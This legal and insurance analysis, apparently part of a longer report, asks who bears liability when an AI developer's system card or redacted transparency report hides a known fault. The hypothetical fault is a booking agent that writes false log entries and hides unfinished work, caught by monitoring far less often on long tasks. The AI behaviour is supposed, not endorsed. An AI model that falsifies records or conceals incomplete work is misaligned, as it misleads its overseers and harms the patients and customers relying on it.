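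The hospital relied on the card, and nobody there had read the confidential summary. The summary still matters because the hospital would use it to prove that the developer knew the card was wrong.

Even if nobody at the hospital opened the card, the claim might survive if the vendor repeated the sentence in its sales presentation. According to Justia's *CACI No. 1906. Misrepresentations Made to Persons Other Than the Plaintiff*, a California model jury instruction with notes, a defendant can't escape liability if it had reason to expect the listener to repeat the statement to the plaintiff. A developer that supplies claims about its model to software vendors has good reason to expect them to repeat those claims to customers.

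A developer that believed its claim but never checked it did not commit fraud. The hospital could try to sue for negligent misrepresentation, but courts let fewer people bring that claim than a fraud claim. The Supreme Court of California has applied a similar limit to claims against careless auditors.

### The redaction notice and half-truths

The card may mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The law distinguishes a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, from a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing on the subject.

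In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to securities fraud. Moab, an investor, claimed that Macquarie had concealed how a shipping-fuel rule would affect a subsidiary. The court held that failing to disclose information, even when a securities regulation requires it, cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes a statement misleading. The court described half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes" (quoted in JD Supra).

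The hospital bought software, not shares, so it can't use the securities rule. But California's Civil Code has a similar rule for ordinary deceit, which covers a person who gives facts that are likely to mislead because another fact is missing.

Suppose the developer's full report contains two results. Its monitoring caught 97 of 100 attempts by the model to hide unfinished work on tasks of under ten minutes, but only 30 of 100 on tasks of over an hour. The developer publishes "our monitoring caught 97 of 100 attempts to hide unfinished work" and blacks out the rest. Whether the hospital has a claim may then depend on the notice beside the redaction:

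| What the developer publishes | What a buyer would think | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| The 97% result, with a notice that it removed "details of test methods" for cybersecurity | The result is complete and only the method is missing | Good claim, because the notice hides the fact that the result has a limit |
| The 97% result, with a notice that it removed "results for longer tasks" for cybersecurity | Longer tasks may have gone differently | Weaker claim, because the hospital knew what to ask |
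| Nothing about monitoring | Nothing | Probably no claim, because this is a pure omission |

An honest notice can therefore weaken the hospital's case, even though the withheld text contained the bad news. The hospital's AI agent works for hours at a time. If the purchasing officer saw that results for longer tasks were missing and signed without asking about them, the developer would argue that the hospital wasn't justified in relying on the 97% figure.

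The developer might go further and argue that a redacted report can never be a half-truth, because any marked redaction warns readers that the account is incomplete. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because a developer could then publish the favourable half of every result and redact the rest. It would do better to ask what the notice of redaction would lead a reasonable buyer to believe. No court appears to have decided that question for an AI transparency report.

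The row on silence may apply even when the law requires a developer to disclose something. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that wrongly left out an assessment of false logs could be penalised, but if courts followed the reasoning in *Macquarie*, the omission alone would not give the hospital a claim.

### The summary that the hospital never saw

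The developer's January summary was accurate, so it contains no misrepresentation for the hospital to sue over. Even if the summary had falsely assured Cal OES that monitoring caught nearly every false log entry, the hospital's claim would normally fail, because the hospital never read the assurance and so couldn't have relied on it.

*Pasternack* shows how strictly New York applies this rule. Fred Pasternack, an airline pilot, couldn't produce a large enough urine sample for a random drug test. He left and came back the same afternoon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated his departure as a refusal and revoked his pilot's certificates. He sued the laboratory for fraud, alleging that its employee had given FAA investigators a false account of his visit. The New York Court of Appeals rejected the fraud claim because the FAA, not Pasternack, had relied on the employee's statements.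 In New York, a false statement made through someone else supports a fraud claim only if the speaker meant it to reach the plaintiff and the plaintiff relied on it.

Other courts are more willing to allow claims when a regulator's public approval rests on a company's private statements. In *Learjet Corporation v. Robert Spenlinhauer* (1990), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Kansas law to the claims of a man who had bought a jet for about $1.37 million. The FAA had certified the model as airworthy but later ordered modifications, for which Learjet charged him $39,253. He alleged that Learjet had obtained the certificate by making false statements to the FAA. The court let his fraud claim go to trial even though he had never seen those statements, because he had relied on the certificate and the FAA had relied on Learjet. It rejected his negligent misrepresentation claim.

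The hospital has no equivalent of the certificate. Cal OES receives the summary but issues nothing, so the hospital could not have relied on the summary indirectly through an official decision.

### Section 536 and an Oregon well

Section 536 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts looks more promising. The Restatement is the same summary of case law that many courts follow on careless auditors. Section 536 applies when a statute requires someone to file information "for the protection of a particular class of persons" and they make a fraudulent misrepresentation in it. Members of that class can recover money they lost by justifiably relying on the misrepresentation in the kind of transaction in which the statute was meant to protect them.

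The Supreme Court of Oregon's *Handy v. Beck* (1978) goes further. State rules required wells to have 18 feet of casing. A driller's sons installed eight and a half feet, but the driller reported 18 in the log filed with the state. Enos and Darlene Handy later bought the property without seeing the log. When the county oiled the road, oil seeped into the well and made it unusable for more than a year.

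The trial court ruled against the Handys because the driller had told them nothing. The state's highest court reversed. It called section 536 "too narrow" for requiring proof that the false filing had reached the buyers, at least where the driller had prevented anyone from correcting the illegal well.

If the developer's summary was false, the hospital could argue that it is in the same position as the Handys, but the two positions differ in three ways.

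The Oregon court easily identified the protected class because well standards exist to protect people who depend on the water. Although the California Legislature mentioned protecting consumers in its findings and wanted the public to have accurate information, the duties it created concern catastrophic risk. A court would probably define the protected class as people whom a catastrophe might kill, injure or ruin, and would probably find that buying booking software is not the kind of transaction those duties cover.

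The well log was also a public record, open to any prospective buyer. According to the official comment on section 536, someone who files required information "always has reason to expect that the information will reach the class of persons" whom the law protects. A developer that files through a confidential portal expects that the information will not reach those people.

The biggest difference from *Handy* is how the regulator would have responded to an accurate filing. In *Handy*, a state official testified that an accurate log would have led the state to demand proper casing, normally within 30 days, and that he would have told the landowner. The driller's lie therefore left the buyers with a bad well. Cal OES doesn't have to review internal-use summaries, and SB 53 gives it no express power to order repairs and no duty to warn customers. The hospital would need evidence that an honest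 summary would have changed something before March, which it probably couldn't find.

Section 536 fits the transparency report better because the developer has to publish the report and expects people to read it. But a hospital that read and relied on a fraudulent transparency report could bring an ordinary fraud claim, so it would hardly need section 536.

### The incident report and the patient

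The false log entries that the developer found while using the model itself could have been a critical safety incident only if they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The hospital couldn't have known in March whether the developer had reported them.

If the developer failed to file a required report, the hospital would struggle to base a claim for damages on that failure. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, a student sued school districts that had once employed a man who went on to work at her school. The districts had recommended him without mentioning complaints about his conduct with students. The Supreme Court of California held that their alleged failure to report the complaints to the authorities, as a state law required, gave her no separate basis for a claim in that case.

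The same decision could help the patient whose cancer was diagnosed late. The court discussed section 310 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm that results when someone acts on a false statement, even if the injured person never heard it. If the hospital trusted the agent with cancer follow-ups because of a system card that the developer knew was false, the patient would not need to have read the card. She would have to show that the developer should have realised its claim was likely to lead hospitals to take an unreasonable risk with patients' health. Section 311 extends liability to some careless statements that lead to physical harm. Neither section covers the hospital's $1.8 million loss, because that loss is financial.

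### What the state laws allow private parties to do

All three statutes reserve their penalties to the state, but they differ in what else they allow.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427. Violations* (2026) provides that the act creates no private right of action, which is a right for private parties to sue over a violation. It doesn't abolish fraud or contract claims that exist without the act. It also lets a developer still argue that another person or factor caused the harm. In the example, the developer could blame the vendor for failing to confirm each booking, or the hospital for running an overloaded system.

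Illinois also rules out a private right of action but expressly preserves existing remedies, so a Chicago hospital could still sue for fraud over a false system card.

California's SB 53 has no clause ruling out private claims. Only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalty, but the act's duties don't limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". A customer could therefore argue that it has a claim under the state's unfair competition law, which the Attorney General used against OpenAI. That law also lets private parties sue if they have lost money because of an unlawful business practice, and a violation of another statute is often enough to show that the practice was unlawful.

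The hospital could argue that publishing a false transparency report violates SB 53's ban on false statements and is therefore an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. The developer would answer that legislators meant only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. The hospital has the better reading of the text, because the clause reserving enforcement to the Attorney General covers only the penalty. But the hospital would still have to show that it relied on the report, and private parties can obtain only court orders and restitution under the unfair competition law, not damages. The hospital might recover some of the $400,000 it paid for the software, if it could show that the money reached the developer, but not the $1.8 million.

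An ordinary negligence claim would also be difficult. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people who have no contract with the defendant, and a breach of a filing duty may not help. In *Pasternack*, the court refused to base a duty of care on federal testing procedures that it considered "ministerial" and that existed to protect the public rather than the people tested.

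### Getting the unredacted text in a lawsuit

Once the hospital has sued, it can demand documents that no customer could get by asking. It would want the redacted text, the January summary, any incident report and the underlying test records. If it sues only the vendor, it can subpoena the developer for them.

The developer will probably object that the documents contain trade secrets. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless refusing would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Judges generally ask whether the party seeking the secret needs it to prove its case. The hospital could easily show that it needs the hidden result for longer tasks, because its half-truth claim depends on that result, but it could not show that it needs the locations of the developer's data centres. A judge who orders disclosure may still issue a protective order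 that lets only the hospital's outside lawyers and technical experts read the text.

The hospital should first ask the developer for the developer's copy of the filing, because California's Office of Emergency Services could resist a subpoena. The office could claim a separate privilege for information that officials receive in confidence, and a judge would have to weigh the public interest in secrecy against the hospital's need.

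If the developer redacted the result from its transparency report in February 2027, SB 53's retention rule requires it to keep the full text until February 2032. The rule covers only text that a developer removes from published documents, so it doesn't require the developer to keep the confidential summary. But a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so the hospital should write to the developer as soon as it discovers the missing bookings in August.

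Five years may also be too short. In California, a fraud victim ordinarily has three years to sue from when it discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. A customer that first had reason in 2033 to suspect a misleading redaction could sue in time but find that the developer had lawfully deleted the unredacted text a year before that suspicion arose.

A harder problem is that courts can dismiss a fraud complaint at the start of the case if it doesn't detail what was false and why. The hospital may need to read the hidden text to give those details, but it may not get the text until its complaint survives. A contract claim against the vendor doesn't need that level of detail, so it may be the easier way to get the documents.

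### The vendor contract

The contract is the only document the hospital can change before it signs. If the vendor warrants that the agent will record an appointment only after the booking system confirms it, each of the 240 false bookings breaches the warranty. The hospital doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or was even careless.

The hospital shouldn't rely on warranties that the law adds automatically. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted in some form, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose unless the contract disclaims that warranty. But a subscription to online software may not qualify as goods, and vendors usually disclaim the warranty anyway.

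The developer's terms limit what the vendor will promise. Large developers' standard commercial terms typically provide the model "as is", exclude liability for indirect losses, and cap other liability at about a year's fees. They often make the customer responsible for checking the model's output. A vendor that accepts such terms will want similar ones in its own contracts. If the hospital agreed to a cap of one year's fees, it could recover at most $400,000 and would bear the other $1.4 million.

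California's Civil Code doesn't let a party use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, so a cap on liability would be unlikely to protect a developer that knowingly published a false claim in its system card. A cap probably would protect a vendor that had passed on the claim in good faith.

Some developers promise that their service will match its documentation. The vendor should ask whether "documentation" includes the system card. If it does, a false statement in the card puts the developer in breach of its contract with the vendor, even if the developer didn't know it was false. The hospital would still have to recover any losses from the vendor, because it has no contract with the developer.

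The hospital could also ask the vendor for a warranty about what it knows, for example that it is "not aware of any fault, test result or incident that makes the published claims about the model materially misleading". The vendor may not know about such problems, so the warranty is much more useful if the developer gives it too. A developer that had just reported false log entries to Cal OES could not honestly sign. If it refused, the hospital would have reason to ask more questions, though it would not learn what was in the summary.

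Notice clauses should avoid the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, because it would miss most of what can go wrong in a hospital. They should instead require the vendor to report any known tendency of the model to falsify records within three days of learning of it. The vendor would need a matching promise from the developer, or it would have nothing to report. Federal health privacy law already requires hospitals' contractors to report security incidents involving patient records, but it may not cover a false entry by an agent that had permission to write in the records.

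The hospital could also ask to read the latest internal-use summary under a confidentiality agreement, which SB 53 allows. An officer of the developer should certify that the copy matches the summary the developer filed. The agreement should allow the hospital to use what it learns to protect patients, because a promise of total secrecy could stop it from warning its doctors.

Reading the summary carries a risk for the hospital. If the hospital learned in March about the false log entries and signed anyway, it could hardly claim later that the system card had deceived it, and the patient's lawyer would ask why it had let the agent handle cancer follow-ups. The hospital should ask for the summary only if someone on its staff can understand and act on it.

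A large hospital group may get some of these terms. A small clinic probably won't, and a small vendor negotiating with a developer that has thousands of customers may not either. Both can still protect themselves through the design of the software. If the agent's work counts as finished only when a separate program finds the appointment in the booking system, a false log entry does much less damage.

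### Drug master files

American drug regulation lets one company rely on another's confidential document without reading it. Suppose a tablet maker buys its active ingredient from a supplier that won't reveal its manufacturing process. The supplier describes the process in a drug master file and sends it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The supplier then gives the tablet maker a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when it reviews the tablet maker's application for approval.

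The FDA ordinarily reviews the master file only when an application refers to it, and checks whether the information supports that particular medicine, but doesn't approve the file. If the file doesn't explain how the supplier removes a toxic solvent, for example, the FDA sends the details to the supplier and tells the tablet maker only that the file has deficiencies. Those deficiencies can delay approval of the tablets. The supplier must notify the companies it has authorised to refer to the file before it changes the relevant information, so that they can update their applications.

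The tablet maker therefore relies on the FDA's decision. It knows that FDA reviewers considered the secret information in connection with its own product and could have refused approval. The FDA can also inspect the supplier's factory. The FDA publishes a list of master files, but a supplier's presence on it shows only that the supplier submitted something.

California's internal-use summaries resemble a master file that no application refers to. For the hospital to rely on one as the tablet maker does, a regulator would have to review it when the vendor applied to sell the booking agent, and check at least the following:

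- **The use.** The regulator would have to read about the false log entries with hospital bookings in mind. A fault that hardly matters in a tool for drafting emails could be unacceptable in one that tracks cancer patients.
- **The evidence.** It would have to rerun some of the developer's tests or inspect the records, since the summary is the developer's own account.
- **The version.** A tablet maker can test each delivery of an ingredient against a specification. A vendor can't inspect a model that runs on the developer's computers, so the regulator would have to confirm that the model on sale was the one in the file and require notice before the developer changed it.
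- **The standard.** It would need a limit, such as no more than one false record in 100,000 bookings, and the power to refuse an application that exceeded it.
- **New faults.** The developer would have to update the file when it learned of a problem, and the regulator would have to tell the vendor if its approval no longer stood.

Setting the standard would be the hardest part. Chemists have agreed methods for measuring the solvent left in a tablet, but a model that behaves well in 100,000 test bookings may behave differently when a hospital's system starts timing out. The regulator could reduce the problem by approving the vendor's whole system, including the separate program that checks each booking, rather than the model alone. The regulator would also need many more technical staff than an office that only receives summaries.

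The FDA could try this on a small scale. It already accepts master files for medical devices, so a developer could describe its model in one and authorise the maker of an AI diagnostic device to refer to that file. The hospital's booking agent would probably not be covered, because federal law generally doesn't treat administrative software as a medical device.

An official approval would give the hospital something like the jet buyer's certificate, but perhaps not the same right to sue. In 2001 the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims against a company accused of lying to the FDA to get a medical device onto the market, because policing such fraud was the FDA's job. If a federal regulator reviewed model files, developers would probably make the same argument, and the hospital would still need the vendor's warranty.

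## What an insurer can ask for and rely on

The hospital group and the developer of the model behind its booking agent may both want insurance, and an insurer will ask each of them about the model. The developer knows what its January summary to Cal OES said about false log entries. The hospital group has never seen that summary, so it can tell the insurer only what it has read in the system card and heard from its vendor.

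Suppose the developer applies for $50 million of liability cover in March 2027, the hospital applies for $5 million, and neither mentions the fault. Whether each policy remains valid depends on what the applicant knew, what the insurer asked, and which law governs the policy.

### What an applicant has to disclose

California requires an insurance applicant to volunteer, in good faith, every fact it knows that is material, or that it believes to be material, if the insurer has no means of finding it out (FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, current in January 2026). Justia's *Article 1. Concealment* (2010) reproduces the surrounding sections, which let an insurer rescind a policy, cancelling it from the start, if the applicant left out a material fact, even by accident. A fact is material if it would probably and reasonably have affected the insurer's view of the contract or the questions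 it asked.

The developer would therefore have to mention the false log entries without being asked, but the hospital would not, because it never learned of them.

The same code gives the developer two possible excuses for not disclosing something. First, an applicant never has to disclose its own judgement, even if the insurer asks for it. This would cover the developer's conclusion that a risk is "low", but not the fact that monitoring caught 30 of 100 attempts to hide unfinished work in a test. An internal-use summary probably contains both. Second, an insurer can waive its right to be told a fact if other information distinctly implies that fact and the insurer doesn't ask about it. If the underwriter read a redaction notice about "results for longer tasks" and asked nothing, the developer could argue that the insurer had waived its right to those results. That argument would be weaker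 if the underwriter knew only that SB 53 requires summaries, because the requirement implies nothing about what this developer's summary contains.

New York puts more of the burden on the insurer. The New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured* (2014) lets an insurer avoid a policy over a false statement of past or present fact, but only if the insurer would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the truth. In *Arch Specialty Insurance Company v Kam Cheung Construction, Inc*, the New York Appellate Division counted charging a higher premium as a refusal. The same court held in *H.B. Singer, Inc. v. Mission Nat'l Ins* (1996) that an applicant's silence about something the insurer never asked about does not ordinarily void a policy unless the applicant intended to defraud. In New York, an insurer that wants to know about monitoring failures should therefore ask about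 them in writing.

An insurer should also write down its own underwriting rules. According to the New York Appellate Digest, an insurer that wants a judge to find a misstatement material without a trial must produce underwriting manuals, bulletins or similar documents showing that it would not have issued the same policy had it known the truth. An insurer that has sold AI cover for only six months may not have a written rule about false log entries.

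In the United Kingdom, the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk". The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The company ought to know what a reasonable search would have revealed, including a search of available information held by others. The Act also treats people as knowing something if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

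A British hospital using the same booking agent could not search the developer's confidential filings. But if its contract required the vendor to report known faults, an insurer might argue that a reasonable search included asking the vendor. Stronger rights to information may therefore increase what the hospital is expected to know. If the hospital's insurance broker also works for the developer and has read the summary in confidence, the act doesn't treat the hospital as knowing what the broker learned that way.

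The British remedies depend on what the insurer would have done without the breach. The act's schedule, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, lets an insurer avoid the policy and keep the premium if the breach was deliberate or reckless. For other breaches, it can avoid the policy only if it would have refused cover, and it must return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion. For example, an insurer that charged £60,000 but would have charged £100,000 pays 60% of the claim, or £1.2 million of a £2 million loss.

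| Situation | California | New York | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows of a material fault, and the insurer doesn't ask | Insurer may rescind, unless it waived the information | Policy ordinarily stands, unless the developer intended to defraud | Insurer has a remedy if it would have refused or changed the terms |
| The hospital doesn't know of the fault and says nothing | Policy stands | Policy ordinarily stands | Policy stands, unless a reasonable search would have revealed the fault |

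The hospital takes a greater risk by answering a question than by staying silent. If the insurer asks on its form whether the agent keeps accurate records, the purchasing officer may copy "yes" from the system card. In New York, even an innocent misstatement can defeat an insurance claim if it is material, so the hospital could lose its cover because it believed the developer. It should answer that the developer claims this in its system card and that the hospital hasn't tested it. If the insurer wants an unqualified "yes", it can pay for a test.

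### Whether a developer must hand over its summary

No state AI law requires a developer to give its internal-use risk summary to an insurer, but the secrecy rules bind only the agency. An insurer can ask the developer for a copy and refuse cover without one. However, the developer's duty to disclose covers facts rather than documents, so it can generally meet that duty by describing the false log entries in its own words.

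The summary still makes it risky for the developer to withhold what it knows, because it shows what the developer's staff knew on a particular date. If the developer wrote in March that it knew of no weakness in its monitoring, an insurer contesting a $50 million claim could demand the January summary in the lawsuit and compare the two. The filing may therefore help the insurer more after a loss than before it sets the premium.

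A developer that gives an insurer the summary takes several risks. The insurer may raise the price or refuse to cover the fault, and many liability policies already exclude claims arising from problems the insured knew about before the policy began. A developer could lose cover for the false log entries by reporting them, but it could lose the whole policy by hiding them. Brokers, and the reinsurers that insure the insurer, may also want to read the summary. A court might later order the insurer to give its copy to the hospital. If the summary includes a lawyer's advice, the developer could lose legal privilege by sharing it.

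Handing over the summary also helps the developer, because in both California and the UK an insurer can't ordinarily complain that an applicant failed to volunteer something the insurer already knew. The developer should make sure the summary reaches the underwriter who decides on the policy, because under the British act it isn't always enough for someone else at the insurer to have seen it. If the developer fears leaks, it could let the underwriter read the document on the developer's premises and could list the important facts in its application.

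The summary might contain less than the insurer hoped, because the statutory duty covers only catastrophic risk and a developer can leave out faults that might cause hundreds of smaller claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Some of the summary may therefore concern disasters that the insurer doesn't cover.

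David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the September accord between the White House and AI companies. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, he pointed out that an insurer might sometimes use a safety problem reported internally under the accord to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability. That would give executives a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

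### Why a bank can't share its rating

American banks face a stricter rule. Examiners give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Four federal agencies learned that some insurers were requesting or requiring these ratings when banks applied for directors' and officers' cover, and responded with a joint warning to banks, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005).

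The agencies explained that the examination report containing the rating belongs to the agency that issued it. A bank may share the report with certain people, such as its directors, lawyers and auditors, but it needs written permission to show it to an insurer or even describe its findings to one. Anyone who does either without permission may face criminal penalties. The agencies also asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to help tell insurers to stop asking.

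Insurers wanted to use the rating as a frame of reference, according to American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*, and private firms sold simulated versions of it. The agencies instead referred insurers to public information, including banks' quarterly financial reports, securities filings, private ratings and enforcement orders.

An AI developer is free to share its summary, but the summary is less useful to an insurer than a bank rating would be. An examiner who has inspected the bank decides its rating, while the developer writes its own summary and Cal OES doesn't have to check it. A bank's insurer can also manage without the rating more easily, because it can use standard quarterly reports to compare one bank's bad loans with another's. An insurer comparing two AI developers may find that they test for false log entries in different ways, or that one doesn't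 publish a test at all.

If a state began to grade AI developers, it would have to decide who owned the grades. Under the banking rule, insurers would not see examiners' conclusions. If developers were allowed to share their grades, insurers might require them from every developer, and one with a poor grade would then have more reason to argue with its examiner than to speak frankly.

### One flaw, many claims

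An insurer can sometimes manage without knowing much about any single customer. If it sells enough policies, the good and bad risks roughly average out, and it can adjust next year's premiums based on this year's claims. Averaging fails if many customers can suffer losses at once for the same reason.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 400 policies, each with a $5 million limit, and each customer has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a year. The insurer expects four claims a year, or $20 million in losses. If the claims are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year, costing at least $50 million, is less than 1%.

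Now suppose 240 of those customers use software built on the same model, and a flaw in that model causes a tenth of them to claim in full.

| | Customers exposed | Share who claim | Full claims | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses, expected in a year | 400 | 1% | 4 | $20 million |
| One flaw in a shared model | 240 | 10% | 24 | $120 million |

The flaw alone costs six times the expected annual loss. If the 400 risks had been independent, the chance of 24 or more claims in a year would have been less than one in 100 billion. The insurer would have had no warning from its past claims, because the customers would have looked independent until the flaw appeared.

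To anticipate this, the insurer needs to know which model each customer uses and how likely that model is to have such a flaw. Even finding out which model each customer uses may be difficult. If 150 of the 240 customers name the model and the other 90 can name only their software vendor, the insurer will estimate the loss at $75 million. Vendors can usually supply the missing names, so insurers should ask for them before renewing a policy.

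A confidential summary could help answer the second question. A hospital's record of accurate bookings gives the insurer little evidence of how the model behaves when a booking system times out. The developer may already have seen the model fail this way in its own offices, and the same fault could affect otherwise unrelated clinics, freight companies and law firms.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described this as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. The newsletter contrasted such a loss with a fault in a widely used model that triggers thousands of claims at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warned that reliance on a few model developers could produce correlated losses.

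An insurer that knows which models its customers use can limit its losses from a flaw in any one model without reading any filing. In the illustration, if it accepted no more than 100 customers on one model, the same flaw would cost it $50 million. It could also cap its total payments for losses from a single model fault, though earlier claims might then use up the money before later ones were paid.

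### AI exclusions in 2026

Some insurers are refusing to cover AI risks they know too little about. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* and *The AI Exclusion Wave* describe these exclusions, and the first also quotes a broader one from the insurer Berkley.

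| Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work, if they arise from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |

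The forms' availability to insurers doesn't mean every policy contains them. AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately, aicentral reported. An AIG spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company automatically adopts Verisk's standard forms, and Chubb also has the option to use them. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. In *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (April 2026), the law firm Jones Day advised that many traditional policies still cover AI losses.

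According to Aon, more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them by name. Customers may benefit from this at first, because courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. But a customer can't be sure of being covered until after a dispute.

If the patient whose cancer diagnosis came late sues the hospital, its professional liability policy might cover her claim, but an exclusion like Berkley's could leave the hospital to pay. Liability policies mainly cover claims by other people, so the hospital would have to claim its own $1.8 million in costs under its cyber or business interruption cover. Those policies may not cover losses from a false entry by software that was allowed to write in the records.

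A company whose systems are broken into by an AI agent may be better insured than the company running the agent. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explained that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible, and that few yet contain AI exclusions. The company running the agent can't assume that its own cyber policy covers an attack on someone else. In the freight example, the warehouse could therefore recover from its insurer while the freight company was still disputing coverage with its own.

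Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to the exclusions. Nick Studer, the head of its insurance brokerage, called them a "backward step" that would increase disputes in an October letter to leading insurers. Marsh said it would advise clients to use other insurers if theirs imposed the exclusions. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in opposing them, but its threat could have some effect because insurers depend on brokers for business.

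### AI cover and the tests behind it

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, listed Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own firm among the start-ups competing to price AI risk or provide cover. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported that dedicated products cover problems such as poor performance, invented answers and harm to third parties, but that the gap between AI risks and available insurance was widening.

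These limits might suit a hospital or software vendor but are small for a leading developer. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". GovAI argued that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinated on data, standards and catastrophe modelling.

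Price is another obstacle. Typical technology liability premiums range from 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, according to Trout, so $50 million of cover would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year. He expected insurers to charge more than 10% for catastrophic AI risks, if they offered cover at all, which would be over $5 million a year for the same limit.

Underwriters of AI policies often use simulations to estimate a system's error rate, a practice the Wall Street Journal called a de facto audit. This gives an insurer evidence that neither the hospital nor the developer produced. In the hospital example, the insurer could run 1,000 practice bookings, make the booking system time out during 100 of them, and compare the agent's log with the appointments the agent made.

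But an insurer has to know what to test. If it ran only five-minute tasks on a fast booking system, the agent might pass every time, because the fault appears on long tasks. One sentence about this in the developer's summary could make the test much more useful. The insurer would also need to repeat the test when the developer changed the model, since a result from March is weak evidence about a version released in July.

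Illinois's public audit reports may eventually show an underwriter that a developer skipped a required test, but the underwriter would still have to find out for itself how the hospital's agent behaves.

### Whether insurers can discipline developers

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will encourage better safeguards as well as pay for losses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compared it to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which sells into this market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly argued that companies seeking lower premiums would adopt better safeguards, which could then become industry standards. A policy that excludes AI removes this incentive to adopt safeguards.

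Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argued that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubted that insurers could do this for many AI risks. They based their argument on cyber insurance, where insurers long lacked data because companies didn't have to report most incidents. Insurers relied on questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its safeguards, and competition discouraged them from asking for more. They therefore set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. When ransomware claims rose sharply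 in 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Even insurers' own claims files were incomplete. Schwarcz and Wolff found that the lawyers insurers provided to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came out in a lawsuit. An AI insurer could have the same trouble learning from the hospital's 240 missing appointments.

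Basing premiums on revenue gives developers little reason to improve their safeguards. If two developers each earn $10 billion and pay the same premium, the one that spends $20 million on better monitoring gets no discount for it. Trout conceded that accurate pricing would be difficult, but said insurers can require a safeguard before they offer cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. He added that even a crude premium makes a risky business more expensive and could slow its growth.

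That is a good answer for simple safeguards. An insurer could require the hospital's vendor to confirm every appointment in the booking system, and could check this without knowing anything about the model. The answer is less convincing for a developer's monitoring of its own agents, because there is no agreement yet, among insurers or anyone else, on what works.

Developers may also be able to ignore an insurer's demands. Stock-market investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in November, so losing a $50 million policy would hardly threaten it. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), added that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

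Trout proposed a narrow legal mandate requiring a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They could not meet this requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. He hoped they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow engineers from its members to assess the risks. The mutual would have the expertise and bargaining power to demand internal-use summaries. But each developer might hesitate to show its weaknesses to an insurer partly owned by its rivals, so the mutual would need strict rules about who could read the summaries.

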